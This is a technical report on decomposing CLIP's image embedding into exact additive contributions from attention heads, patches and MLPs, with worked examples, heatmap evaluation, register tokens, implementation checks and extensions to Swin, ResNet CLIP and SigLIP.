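Let $x'$ be the class token's final state after someone has removed or replaced any of its terms, and let $s'$ be its standard deviation. With own-mean centring, both versions of the embedding contain the same vector $u=P\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,C\,x'$:

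$$M_{\text{frozen}}=\frac{u}{s}+P\beta,\qquad M_{\text{recomputed}}=\frac{u}{s'}+P\beta$$

If the projected bias $P\beta$ were zero, the recomputed embedding would be the frozen one multiplied by $s/s'$. That factor is positive, so the two embeddings would point in the same direction, and both norms would give the same cosine similarities and the same winning category. In the example without the attention layer, the frozen norm gives $(0.25,0.75,-0.25,-0.75)$ and the recomputed norm gives $(0.45,1.34,-0.45,-1.34)$, which is 1.79 times the first vector.

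In a language model, by contrast, rescaling the scores changes the output probabilities, because softmax ignores a constant added to every score but not a factor that multiplies them all. Scaling the scores up makes the model more confident. Baroni and colleagues studied three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP of GPT-2 Medium, which have large weights but push all scores about equally. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average over the dataset made the original model's predictions worse but had no effect in the version without layer norms. This supports earlier work by Stolfo and others that these neurons act through the divisor. A neuron in CLIP's last MLP that only changed the divisor would not affect cosine similarities, apart from the effect of the bias.

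The bias is a real exception, because the layer norm adds it after the division. Multiplying the recomputed embedding by $s'/s$, which changes no ranking, gives

$$\frac{s'}{s}\,M_{\text{recomputed}}=M_{\text{frozen}}+\left(\frac{s'}{s}-1\right)P\beta$$

So the whole error of the frozen norm, as far as categories are concerned, is that it gives the bias the wrong weight relative to everything else. For two categories with unit-length text vectors $t_1$ and $t_2$, the first is ahead under the recomputed norm exactly when

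$$\langle t_1-t_2,\,M_{\text{frozen}}\rangle+\left(\frac{s'}{s}-1\right)\langle t_1-t_2,\,P\beta\rangle>0$$

If we add a bias to the example, the frozen and recomputed norms can disagree about which label wins. Let $P$ be the identity matrix and $\beta=(0.7,0,0,0)$, and let the text vectors be $(0,1,0,0)$ for "crane" and $(1,0,0,0)$ for "boxer". The intact embedding gives "boxer" 1.7 and "crane" 1. Without the attention layer, the frozen norm gives "boxer" 0.95 and "crane" 0.75, so "boxer" stays ahead and the layer seems not to affect the decision. The recomputed norm gives "boxer" 1.15 and "crane" 1.34, so "crane" wins.

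This required a large bias and the removal of the largest term. Removing a term $c$ changes the standard deviation by at most $\sigma(c)$, the standard deviation of $c$, so $s'/s$ differs from 1 by at most $\sigma(c)/s$. If a head's output has 2% of the final state's standard deviation, removing it changes the relative weight of the bias by at most 2%. Removing many layers at once increases the risk.

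This report does not measure how often the two norms give different categories in CLIP itself. Doing so would take little compute, since it would only require rerunning the final layer norm and the projection on each altered state, not the attention layers or MLPs, and counting the images whose category differs.

### Measures that remain exposed

The protection covers comparisons between texts for one embedding, and it depends on centring each piece by its own mean. Gandelsman and colleagues instead give every attention piece an equal share of the constant. Removing one of the Large model's 384 heads then also removes 1/384 of the projected bias and 1/384 of the mean correction, rather than that head's own part of the correction. The remaining vector can point in a slightly different direction from the properly centred one. Replacing $P_I$ with $P_IC$ and keeping the bias as a separate term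 avoids this.

Even with the right centring, the size of a single contribution can differ from the change in cosine similarity when that term is removed. Take the example without a bias, and a text vector that points along $(1,0,-1,0)$. The intact cosine similarity is 0.71. With the length of the embedding frozen, the attention layer contributes 0.53, so subtracting its contribution would leave 0.18. The actual cosine similarity without the attention layer is 0.32 under either norm, because the remaining vector is shorter and the cosine divides by its new length. To find the effect of a removal on the cosine, a user should subtract the term from the embedding and recompute the cosine, rather than rely on the contribution.

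The layer norm divisor differs from image to image, which can also distort comparisons of raw inner products across images. Gandelsman and colleagues retrieve the images for which a head's contribution has the largest inner product with a text embedding. They also find images with similar colours or numbers of objects by taking the inner product of one head's contributions to two images. In either search, one image can rank above another even if the head wrote the same vector for both.

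Dividing each contribution by the length of its image's embedding cancels the divisor $s$, apart from the bias, and leaves the head's share of the cosine similarity. To compare the writes themselves, one can instead multiply each contribution by its image's $s$.

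## Splitting attention into heads and patches

An attention layer's term in the sum, $a^l$, is a sum over the layer's heads and the tokens they attend to. Expanding every $a^l$ gives one term for each combination of layer, head and token. A user can then group these terms by head or by patch.

### What one head writes to the class token

Let $z_i^{l-1}$ be the vector of token $i$ just before block $l$, with $i=0$ for the class token and $i=1,\dots,N$ for the patches. If we ignore biases for now, head $h$ uses its value matrix $W_V^{l,h}$ to map each token to a value vector, $v_i=W_V^{l,h}\,\mathrm{LN}^l(z_i^{l-1})$. It adds $W_O^{l,h}\sum_i\alpha_i^{l,h}v_i$ to the class token's residual stream, where $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ are the class token's attention weights and $W_O^{l,h}$ is the head's output matrix.

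The output matrix can go inside the sum, where it meets the value matrix. Writing $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ for the product $W_O^{l,h}W_V^{l,h}$ gives the formula of Gandelsman and colleagues:

$$a^l=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{N}x_i^{l,h},\qquad x_i^{l,h}=\alpha_i^{l,h}\;W_{VO}^{l,h}\;\mathrm{LN}^l(z_i^{l-1})$$

(Their main text leaves out the layer norm and their appendix restores it. The appendix also puts the matrix to the right of the token, which doesn't fit their column vectors and is best ignored.)

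The attention weight $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is a positive number that gives token $i$'s share in the head's average, and it varies with the image. The matrix $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ is the same for every image and token. It determines which properties of a token the head reads and in which direction it writes them. The last factor is the token's content, rescaled by the layer norm at the start of the layer. Elhage and colleagues stress that this cleanly separates which tokens a head reads, determined by the attention weights, from what it takes from them and how it writes it, determined by $W_{VO}$.

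In the Large model, $W_{VO}$ is a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, but the 16 heads divide the 1,024 dimensions among them, so each value vector has only 64 entries. Each head's output therefore lies in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions.

### Why the attention weights need no linearization

The attention weights come from a softmax, which is anything but linear. With $q$ for the class token's query and $k_i$ for the key of token $i$,

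$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{64}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{64}}}$$

so every weight depends on every token. The formula for $x_i^{l,h}$ is exact all the same. The head computes its weights before it writes anything, and by the time it does write, each weight is an ordinary number that a program can record. The same goes for the layer norm at the entrance to the layer. Only the final layer norm needs freezing, because it acts on the finished sum.

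Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment in which we run the model once, collect all the attention weights, and then run it again with those weights held fixed. In their small models, which have no MLPs, the second run is a linear function of the tokens.

The recorded attention weights are valid only for the intact image. Each head's weights must sum to one, so if a head could not attend to one patch, its weights on the others would increase.

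### Where the biases go

The formula above leaves out the value bias $b_V^{l,h}$, which each head adds to all its value vectors, and the output bias $b_O^l$, which the layer adds once after combining the heads. A copy of OpenCLIP's attention code on Hugging Face contains both, as well as query and key biases. The query and key biases act only through the attention weights, so the measured weights already include their effect.

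The value bias simplifies because the weights sum to one:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N}\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_O^{l,h}b_V^{l,h}=W_O^{l,h}b_V^{l,h}$$

Wherever the head looks, the bias adds the same vector to the class token. This vector clearly belongs to the head, but its division among the tokens is a matter of choice. A user can give each token a share in proportion to its attention weight, which follows the order of the computation, or keep the vector as one constant per head. The second option seems better for studying patches. With the first, a patch gets credit merely because the head attends to it, even if nothing in its token matters. (The additive parameter of the layer norm at the entrance behaves in the same way. It contributes a constant to every head, which the formula spreads over the tokens by attention.)

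The output bias doesn't belong to any particular head or token. It can be kept as a separate constant or divided equally among the terms, like the constant $k_I$ from the final layer norm. The terms no longer add up to the layer's output if either bias is left out, so it's worth checking the sum.

### Adding up by head or by patch

To bring a term into the joint space, multiply it by the projection that includes the frozen layer norm:

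$$c_{i,l,h}=P_I\,x_i^{l,h}$$

plus whatever share of the constants the user has chosen to give it. Adding over tokens gives the head contribution, and adding over layers and heads gives the patch contribution:

$$c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}=\sum_{i=0}^{N}c_{i,l,h},\qquad c_{\text{token}}^{i}=\sum_{l,h}c_{i,l,h}$$

The Large model has 384 head contributions and 256 patch contributions, plus one for the class token, which also attends to itself. Each contribution is a sum, stored as a vector of 768 numbers. Keeping only these sums avoids storing 98,688 vectors per image.

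For example, suppose an attention layer has two heads and an image has two patches, and each vector's score is its inner product with one text's vector. Head 1 gives the class token, patch 1 and patch 2 attention weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Its value-output matrix, followed by the projection, turns the three tokens into vectors with scores of 0, 2 and −2. Multiplying each weight by its score gives contributions of 0, 1.4 and −0.2. Head 2 has weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 and scores of 0, 1 and 1, so its contributions are 0, 0.1 and 0.5.

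| | Class token | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Head total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0 | 1.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Head 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Token total | 0 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

The heads contribute 1.2 and 0.6, and the patches contribute 1.5 and 0.3. Both pairs add up to 1.8 because they are sums of the same table, grouped by head or by patch. The head and patch contributions are therefore not separate evidence about the image, and adding them together would count everything twice. Each grouping also hides detail. For example, at patch 2, head 2 contributes 0.5 in favour of the text and head 1 contributes 0.2 against it, but the patch's total of 0.3 shows only weak support.

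A patch's contribution is its share of the intact image's score, and it doesn't predict the score of an image with that patch masked. If patch 1 in the table were masked, the softmax of head 1 would give the class token a weight of 0.67 and patch 2 a weight of 0.33, and the head's total would be −0.67. Head 2's total would be 0.56, so the score would be −0.11, whereas removing patch 1's column from the table leaves 0.3.

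Neither grouping gives the whole embedding, because both leave out the initial class token and the MLP terms. Gandelsman and colleagues at one point equate the embedding with the sum of the token contributions alone, but that equation is missing these terms. Peng and colleagues average the missing terms over a batch of images and add an equal share of the average to each patch. Their patch vectors then sum only approximately to the embedding, because the average replaces each image's own MLP terms.

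### Describing heads with text

Each head's contribution is a vector in the joint space, so its inner product with a text's vector is that head's part of the text's score. Gandelsman and colleagues also looked for sentences that describe how a head's contribution varies between images. They started with 3,498 sentences, most of them generic image descriptions they had ChatGPT write. Their algorithm, TextSpan, picks the sentence vector along which the head's contributions vary most, removes that direction from the contributions and the remaining sentence vectors, and repeats.

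Some heads in the last four layers of the Large model have a recognizable theme. The top sentences for L22.H11 are mostly about colour (charcoal gray, sepia, red), those for L22.H1 are about shapes, and those for L23.H10 are about how many people or things are in the picture. Other heads have no clear theme. The first five sentences for L20.H10 mention a bowl, a bottle, "Nostalgic pathways", a laptop and an ocean view.

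As a check, they replaced the contribution of each of these 64 heads with its projection onto 60 sentences, held everything else at its average, and got 72.77% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, against 75.25% for the intact model. They describe this as compressing a 768-dimensional vector into 60 dimensions, but each head's output spans only 64 dimensions (plus one or two from the shared constant), so 60 sentences can cover nearly all of them regardless of their content. Comparing the pools is more informative. For every number of sentences they tried, from 10 to 60, the ChatGPT sentences preserved more accuracy than the same number of common words or random vectors.

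The architecture defines the heads, and CLIP's computation may not divide along the same lines. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) studies transformers trained on artificial sequences with several independent hidden factors, for which the correct computation is known. Even there, the heads need not divide the factors neatly among themselves, because the task constrains only the sum of their outputs. A CLIP head without a clear single role may be computing part of something that several heads compute together. Its contribution would then be a correct term in the sum but have no meaning on its own.

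### Heatmaps for a text

The patch contributions show which parts of an image support a text. The inner product of each patch's contribution with the text's vector measures that patch's support. Arranging these values in the patches' original positions (a 16 by 16 grid for the Large model) and colouring them by value gives a heatmap.

Gandelsman and colleagues then subtract the average of the heatmaps for all ImageNet class descriptions, in order to remove what they call bias terms. Let $t$ be the text's vector and $\bar t$ the average vector of the class descriptions. The inner product is linear, so

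$$\text{heat}_i(t)=\langle c_{\text{token}}^i,\,t\rangle-\langle c_{\text{token}}^i,\,\bar t\,\rangle=\langle c_{\text{token}}^i,\,t-\bar t\,\rangle$$

The subtraction is equivalent to replacing the text vector with one that points from the average class towards the class in question. In the example above, the text got 1.5 from patch 1 and 0.3 from patch 2. Suppose the average class gets 1.3 from patch 1 and −0.2 from patch 2. The heatmap values are then 0.2 and 0.5, so patch 2 is now brighter. Patch 1 supports nearly every category about equally, so it does little to distinguish this one from the rest.

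The heatmap divides a category's lead over the average category among the patches, leaving out the parts due to the MLPs, the class token and any constants kept separate. This lead is the right quantity for zero-shot classification, because a category wins by scoring higher than the others, whatever its raw score. To see why CLIP scores "crane" above "boxer" for one image, a user can subtract the "boxer" heatmap from the "crane" heatmap, and Gandelsman and colleagues show some examples of this. Splitting a constant equally among the patches shifts the whole heatmap up or down without changing its pattern, but distributing a value bias by attention changes it.

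Leaving out the sum over heads gives a heatmap for each head. For an image that includes the Eiffel Tower, the support for the direction "Photo taken in Paris, France" in head L22.H13 comes from the patches that show the tower. Gandelsman and colleagues present these maps as illustrations and don't measure how often they are right.

### The segmentation test

They did evaluate the ordinary heatmaps on ImageNet-segmentation, a set of 4,276 ImageNet validation images in which annotators marked the object's pixels. For each image, they computed the heatmap for the correct class, labeled every pixel above a threshold "object" and the rest "background", and compared these labels with the annotation. Pixel accuracy is the percentage of pixels labeled correctly. The mIoU (mean intersection over union) divides the area where prediction and annotation overlap by the area covered by either, and averages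 the result. The mAP (mean average precision) uses the heatmap's values without a threshold and is high when object pixels rank above background pixels.

The competitors were other ways of drawing heatmaps for the same purpose. They included Grad-CAM, which uses gradients, and a 2021 method for transformers by Chefer, Gur and Wolf. These are the results from 2023:

| Heatmap | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
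|---|---|---|---|
| Patch contributions | 75.21 | 54.50 | 81.61 |
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf | 69.21 | 47.47 | 78.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 70.27 | 44.50 | 70.30 |
| Raw attention weights | 65.67 | 43.83 | 76.05 |

The patch contributions scored best on all three measures, beating the method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf by 7 points of mIoU. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) reports better segmentations from a later method, which averages the activation maps of MLP neurons related to the class name. This kind of localization is not unique to CLIP. *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* describes similar maps in ordinary vision transformers that classify images into 1,000 fixed categories.

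A good score is evidence that, for the correct class, the largest patch terms tend to fall on the object. The training loss did not require this, and terms scattered at random over the image would have scored poorly.

The score is weaker evidence that the terms respond to the particular text. Attention weights inside the image encoder don't depend on any text, and they still reach an mAP of 76.05, so a good part of the score must come from finding the main object regardless of the text. A stricter test would use images with two labelled objects, compute a heatmap for each label, and check that the heatmap moves from one object to the other. The heatmaps for pairs of texts suggest that it often would, but those are selected examples.

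The test is also weak evidence of whether a heatmap correctly explains CLIP's score. Suppose CLIP recognizes a waterbird partly by the water. An accurate heatmap would then highlight the water, and the test would count those pixels as errors. This is a realistic concern, because on Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes birds onto land or water backgrounds, the Large model is only 47.7% accurate on its worst combination of bird and background. The patch terms are exact by construction (up to the treatment of constants), so no segmentation test is needed to show that they add up. The test does show that CLIP mostly reads from the object when it scores the right class.

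### A patch token is not a patch

The phrase "reads from the object" also needs care, because the token that a head reads no longer represents only one square of the image. A patch token contains only its own pixels and position when it enters the first block. Each attention layer then adds information from other tokens. The last four attention layers of the Large model, which supply most of the direct effect, read tokens that have been through at least 20 blocks.

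In a simple example, patch 1 shows a crane and patch 2 shows sky. In block 1, a head copies 0.8 units of "crane" from patch 1's token into patch 2's token. In block 2, the class token reads only from patch 2. Patch 2 therefore contributes 0.8 along the text direction "crane" and patch 1 contributes nothing, even though painting over the crane would remove the entire 0.8. Patch contributions show where the class token read information, which can differ from where that information first entered the network.

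The same ambiguity affects the class token's column in the table. By the late layers, the class token has collected information from the patches, and when it attends to itself, the formula attributes that information to the class token. Gandelsman and colleagues leave this column out of their heatmaps because removing it reduces accuracy only slightly.

Patch tokens appear to carry information from elsewhere in the image. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier to predict an image's ImageNet category from a single output token of the Base-sized OpenCLIP model. Accuracy was 75.77% with the class token and 59.22% with one patch token chosen at random from the 196 in the image. A square of 16 by 16 pixels is rarely enough to tell 1,000 categories apart, so most of the patch token's accuracy presumably comes from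 other parts of the image. This is limited evidence about the patch contributions, because the classifier used tokens from the end of the network, while the class token reads them at least one block earlier. Information that a trained classifier can extract from a token is also not necessarily information that CLIP's own heads use.

However, the segmentation results suggest that the tokens are not thoroughly mixed, because if every token held the same summary of the image, the patch contributions could not trace an object's outline. Each patch token seems to combine information from its own surroundings and the rest of the image, in proportions that vary from token to token.

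Peng and colleagues rely on the local part of the blend. They compare each patch vector with all the class texts and treat a patch as background to the extent that no class fits it well. They then use one weighted average of the patch vectors as an embedding of the background alone and another as an embedding of the object alone. However, the background embedding also includes anything the background patches have absorbed from the object. Their full method raised accuracy on images with misleading backgrounds, which suggests that the separation is good enough to be useful but doesn't show that it is clean.

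### High-norm tokens

The most extreme mixing occurs in about 2% of tokens, whose vectors are about ten times as long as those of other patch tokens. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found these tokens in several families of vision transformers, including OpenCLIP (*Vision Transformers Need Registers*, 2023). They tend to appear in patches that look just like their neighbours, such as patches of plain background.

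Darcet and colleagues examined high-norm tokens mainly in DINOv2, a model from Meta that learns from images without captions. A linear classifier could tell an ordinary token's position in the image 41.7% of the time, but a high-norm token's position only 22.8% of the time. High-norm tokens were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels, but they were far better for identifying the subject of the whole image. A classifier given a single token recognized car models with 85.2% accuracy if the token was high-norm and 10.8% if it was ordinary. They propose that the network identifies patches that contain little information and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image. When they trained models with a few extra blank tokens, which they called registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared.

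OpenCLIP shows a milder version of this. Baxevanakis and colleagues got 69.48% accuracy on ImageNet from a high-norm token, ten points more than from an ordinary one. Their evidence that high-norm tokens lose local information is mixed. Pixel reconstruction from these tokens was much worse, but a classifier predicted their exact position slightly more often than that of ordinary tokens (8.19% against 6.76%), though with a larger average error.

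In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) worked out how the tokens arise in OpenCLIP's Base model with 16-pixel patches. The long vectors appear about halfway through the 12 blocks, right after an MLP in which fewer than ten neurons are strongly active at exactly those positions. From then on, the class token attends heavily to those positions. The researchers then copied the highest activation of each of ten such neurons to a patch they chose and set the neuron's activation to zero everywhere else. The long vector appeared at the chosen patch, and the class token's attention moved there too.

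These tokens affect patch contributions because they attract attention and hold information about the whole image. Each patch's contribution is multiplied by its attention weight. The length of the token's vector doesn't matter here, because the layer norm at the start of each attention layer rescales every token. For example, a patch of empty sky can make a large contribution to "crane" without containing any part of the crane. Subtracting the average class removes only the part of that contribution that all categories share.

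In a further experiment, Jiang and colleagues moved the long vectors out of the image and into an extra token that started out as zeros. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%, whereas switching the neurons off lowered it by about 20%. Classification therefore depends on these tokens but hardly on where they are. Their location strongly affects a heatmap, though, because the same information, with the same effect on the classification, can appear in different patches or in none.

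They also moved the long vectors onto patches containing misleading text, using OpenAI's original CLIP, which readily mistakes an object for a word written on it. The text fooled the model on 50.5% of about 1,000 test images before the change and 7.5% after it. Blanking out the text in the image gave about the same result. At least in this case, a patch that received a long vector stopped passing on its own content.

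Moving the long vectors out of the image and into an extra token improves attention maps somewhat. Jiang and colleagues averaged the class token's last-layer attention over all heads and scored the result on the same 4,276 images that Gandelsman and colleagues used. With the extra token, OpenCLIP's mIoU rose from 34.7 to 40.0 and its mAP from 79.2 to 82.1, while pixel accuracy fell from 76.0 to 74.2. These numbers aren't comparable with those in the table above, where raw attention has quite different scores, and they don't measure how much patch contributions would improve. Recomputing the patch contributions with the extra token would measure that directly, since the heatmap could change while the model's predictions stayed almost the same.

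A check for this problem in a particular heatmap should cover the attention weights as well as the token lengths. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that for some images, one patch dominated the attention map of DINOv2's Large version even though its token had a normal length.

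## Computing the terms on a real model

A program can get every term from one run of the image encoder, since the terms combine numbers that the network computes anyway. Most implementations discard those numbers right after using them, so programs usually save them with a hook, a function that runs whenever a chosen layer finishes and can store the layer's output.

### Recording one image

Load the model in 32-bit precision, switch it to evaluation mode (which turns off any random dropout), and prepare the image with the model's own resizing and colour normalization. For the Large model with 14-pixel patches, ViT-L/14, the steps are then:

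1. Record the class token as it enters the first block, after the layer norm that CLIP applies there. This is $e$.
2. In each attention layer, record the value vectors of all 257 tokens (64 numbers per head) and the class token's attention weights (257 per head). The attention weights of the patch tokens play no part in the sum.
3. Record what each attention layer and each MLP add to the class token, $a^l$ and $m^l$.
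4. Record the class token's final state $x$, and compute its mean $\mu$ and divisor $s$.
5. Multiply each value vector by its attention weight and by its head's output matrix, then apply the scale and the projection. Project $e$ and every $m^l$ in the same way.
6. Add everything up, including the biases and the constant $k_I$, and compare the total with the embedding that the model itself returns.

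Step 2 must account for the layout of the weights. The copy of OpenCLIP's attention code on Hugging Face computes queries, keys and values with one matrix and one bias vector, then splits the result into three equal parts. Each head uses a slice of 64 entries in each part and the matching 64 columns of the output matrix.

Step 5 can take as much computation as running the network. Projecting 98,688 vectors from 1,024 dimensions to 768 takes about 78 billion multiplications, the same number as applying all the weight matrices in the 24 blocks to 257 tokens. Multiplying the projection by each head's output matrix once, and dividing by $s$ only at the end, avoids most of this work. The resulting 768 × 64 matrices can be reused for every image, which reduces the computation to about 5 billion multiplications per image.

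### Checking the sum

The natural measure of how well the total matches the model's embedding is the length of their difference divided by the length of the embedding. In 32-bit precision this should be around one in a million, and anything above one in ten thousand should be investigated. Cosine similarity is not sensitive enough for this check, because a total that is off by 1% of the embedding's length in a perpendicular direction still has a cosine similarity of 0.99995 with the embedding.

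If the final check fails, two intermediate checks narrow down the cause. The head and token terms of each attention layer should add up to $a^l$, and $e$ plus all the layer outputs should add up to $x$. Running both on several images helps, because some mistakes produce the same gap every time:

| What the checks show | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The terms miss $a^l$ by the same vector for every image | A missing value bias or output bias |
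| Every $a^l$ matches, but the layer sum misses $x$ by the same vector for every image | The program recorded the class token before the norm at the entrance to the first block |
| The terms miss $a^l$ by a vector that varies between images | Wrong attention weights, for example weights averaged over the heads |
| The layer sum matches $x$, but the total is about 0.05% too short | A standard deviation computed with 1,023 in the denominator instead of 1,024 |
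| The total points in the right direction but has the wrong length | The model scaled its embedding to length one before returning it |
| Small, irregular gaps appear everywhere | 16-bit precision |

The attention weights are often unavailable to record, because a fused attention routine computes the softmax and the weighted average in one operation and never stores the weights, which saves time and memory. The example code on Hugging Face's *CLIP* documentation page loads the model with such a routine. According to SemanticDiff's *Fix CLIPOutput attentions not being returned*, a bug in version 5 of the Transformers library made CLIP return nothing in place of the weights, even when the user had requested them. Towhee, another library with a CLIP implementation, also runs attention without returning the weights, but has a separate hook to capture them.

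To get the attention weights, a user can switch to a slower, unfused routine, or keep the fast one and recompute the weights from the queries and keys. Recomputing them takes 257 inner products per head, followed by a softmax, because the calculation uses only the class token's query. Computing the head contributions doesn't require the weights, because the input to the attention layer's output matrix already contains each head's weighted average as a block of 64 numbers. A hook can record that input if the implementation runs the output matrix as a separate module.

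The original CLIP code can run in 16-bit precision, which can cause rounding errors when the terms are summed. Voxel51's documentation for *fiftyone.utils.clip.model*, a copy of that code, lists a function that converts the weights to 16-bit numbers and a layer norm adapted to them. These numbers have only about three significant digits, so if a program adds 98,688 small terms one by one to a 16-bit total, any term smaller than about 1/2,000 of the running total can be lost to rounding. Converting the whole model to 32 bits before the run is safer than converting the recorded numbers afterwards.

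The check can pass despite several kinds of error. It compares the terms with the model as loaded, so it can't detect that the model was loaded with the wrong activation function in its MLPs. Reproducing a published accuracy tests for that, and Gandelsman and colleagues report 75.25% on ImageNet for the Large OpenCLIP model. The check also can't detect that two patches have been swapped, because the total stays the same. And if a program computes one term by subtracting all the others from the embedding, the check passes even when the others are wrong.

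### Matching the published conventions

The project page of Gandelsman and colleagues links to their code, but its formula would fail the check if taken literally. Like the paper's equation for token contributions, the formula omits the initial class token and the MLPs. It also omits the class token's attention to itself. The paper's appendix is a better guide because it includes the frozen layer norm and the equal shares of the constant, though its equations do not divide by the length of the embedding.

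Code may follow different conventions from the equations, and two tests show which ones an implementation uses. If all the terms add up to a vector of length one for every image, the code has divided by the embedding's length. Subtracting $P_Ix_i^{l,h}$, computed by hand and divided by that length if necessary, from the code's own term shows how the code distributes the constant. The difference is the same vector for every layer, head and token of an image if the code uses equal shares, and varies from term to term if it centres each term with its own mean.

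### How much to store

The 98,688 attention terms of one image take up 303 MB, since each term has 768 numbers and each number takes four bytes. Gandelsman and colleagues average their terms over ImageNet's validation set, which has 50,000 images. Storing all the attention terms for that set would take about 15 TB.

| What to keep | Per image | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Every attention term | 303 MB | 15.2 TB |
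| Every attention term in the last four layers | 50.5 MB | 2.5 TB |
| Head contributions | 1.18 MB | 59 GB |
| Head contributions in the last four layers | 0.20 MB | 9.8 GB |
| Token contributions (patches and class token) | 0.79 MB | 39 GB |
| Every attention term's inner product with one text | 0.39 MB | 20 GB |
| The same, for the last four layers | 0.07 MB | 3.3 GB |
| Head outputs before the output matrix | 0.10 MB | 4.9 GB |

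A program can process one attention layer at a time, adding its terms to the head and token totals and then discarding them, so it never has to store all the terms at once. This takes about 13 MB of memory per image.

Keeping only the last four attention layers cuts storage by a factor of six. The stored terms then no longer add up to the embedding, so it makes sense to run the sum check first and then store the sum of all the other terms as a single vector, which takes only 3 KB.

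Storing inner products with chosen texts replaces each 768-number vector with one number per text. This saves a lot of space for a handful of texts, but it takes more space than storing the vectors when there are more than 768 texts, as with the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Adding a text later requires running the images through the model again.

For head contributions, the last row of the table is the best bargain, since it is twelve times smaller than the full vectors and loses nothing. Let $u^{l,h}$ be the 64 numbers that a head produces before its output matrix, including the value bias. With own-mean centring, the head's score for a text vector $t$ is

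$$\langle t,c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}\rangle=\frac1s\,\big\langle g_t^{l,h},\,u^{l,h}\big\rangle,\qquad g_t^{l,h}=\big(W_O^{l,h}\big)^{\top}C\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,P^{\top}t$$

The vector $g_t^{l,h}$ depends on the text and the head but not on the image, so a user can compute it once and score all 50,000 images with 64-dimensional inner products. The only other values to store for each image are $s$ and, if the user prefers equal shares, $\mu$.

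### Variants of the vision transformer

Some OpenCLIP settings also change the terms of the sum. A configuration file on Hugging Face that appears to come from OpenCLIP includes an option called layer scale, which multiplies each layer's output by learned numbers before adding it to the residual stream. When this option is on, the hook must record the output after the multiplication.

An image encoder can also average its final tokens instead of using the class token. A layer's term is then the average of what the layer writes to those tokens, so the program has to record the layer's output at each one. MLP outputs at patch tokens now have a direct effect, and every attention term has both a sending and a receiving token. If the final layer norm comes before the averaging, each token also has its own $\mu$ and $s$.

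Windowed attention complicates the derivation further. In Swin, a vision transformer that uses it, each token attends only to tokens in the same small window, and the network repeatedly merges neighbouring tokens into one. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, automated the derivation so that nobody has to redo it for every design. Their algorithm, RepDecompose, uses the computation graph, which records every operation in the forward pass and its inputs. It works backwards from the final vector through the linear operations until it reaches a nonlinear one. Whenever an operation sums several terms, the algorithm separates them and applies the remaining linear steps to each.

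The number of parts grows quickly, so Balasubramanian and colleagues stop at whole attention heads and MLPs, and combine the early layers into one vector. That leaves 65 components for DeiT, an ordinary vision transformer, and 134 for Swin. The tokens in these terms are the inputs to each component. After a merge in Swin, one token represents several patches even before attention mixes them, which makes the heatmap coarser.

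The decomposition carries over to models such as DeiT and Swin much better than the text labels do. These models have no text encoder, and their terms don't lie in CLIP's joint space, so Balasubramanian and colleagues trained a linear map for each component to make the mapped terms add up approximately to CLIP's embedding of the same image. For DeiT, the average cosine distance between the sum and CLIP's embedding was 0.17, so the exact sum check applies only before the mapping. They also compared the ten best category descriptions of each component with those from DeiT's own classifier, and on average only 18.5% matched exactly. With a single map for all components, 8% matched.

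### ResNet CLIP

The layer sum fails for the versions of CLIP that use a ResNet, a convolutional network. A ResNet also adds each block's output to a running sum, but it applies a ReLU after each addition, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If three blocks output 2, −3 and 4, the ReLU turns the −1 after the second block into 0, so the final value is 4, while the outputs add up to 3.

One could freeze each ReLU by recording which entries it set to zero, much as one freezes the final layer norm. That would restore an exact sum for a single image. But the first block's 2 would then count as 0 because of what the second block added, so the term would no longer be a direct effect in the earlier sense.

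Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, decompose only ResNet CLIP's final attention-pooling layer. This layer treats each location in the last convolutional output as a token and adds a class token equal to their average. The class token's attention output is the embedding, with no residual addition, MLP or layer norm after it, so the embedding is a sum over heads and locations without any freezing. Because the class token is an average of the locations, a user can also divide its own term among them, except for the part that comes from a position vector.

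Each token here is a list of neuron activations, so the sum can go one level deeper. Let $z_{i,n}$ be the activation of neuron $n$ at location $i$ (including the position vector), and let $w^{n,h}$ be the vector that head $h$ writes for one unit of that activation. Ignoring biases, the contribution of the neuron through the head is

$$r^{n,h}=\Big(\sum_i\alpha_i^h\,z_{i,n}\Big)\,w^{n,h}$$

The formula guarantees that a single direction is enough to describe each neuron-head pair, since only the number in brackets changes from image to image. Each pair therefore needs just one stored number per image. Bu and Gandelsman present the single direction as a finding. When they replaced every pair's contribution with a one-dimensional approximation, accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 70.7%. The same treatment of whole neurons lowered it to 66.9%, because a whole neuron writes through all the heads at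 once, along a different direction for each.

### SigLIP and other encoders with a learned query

SigLIP, an image-text model from Google, has no class token. After the last block, a learned query attends to the patch tokens and collects their content into one vector. Code on Hugging Face for a pooling layer of this type adds an MLP at the end. With $u$ for the attention output, the pooled vector is

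$$u+\mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{LN}(u)\big)$$

The first part splits exactly over the pooling layer's heads and the final patch tokens. The MLP part must stay a single term because its nonlinear function acts on all their contributions together. Leaving this term out would make the sum check fail, and the architecture does not guarantee that the term is small.

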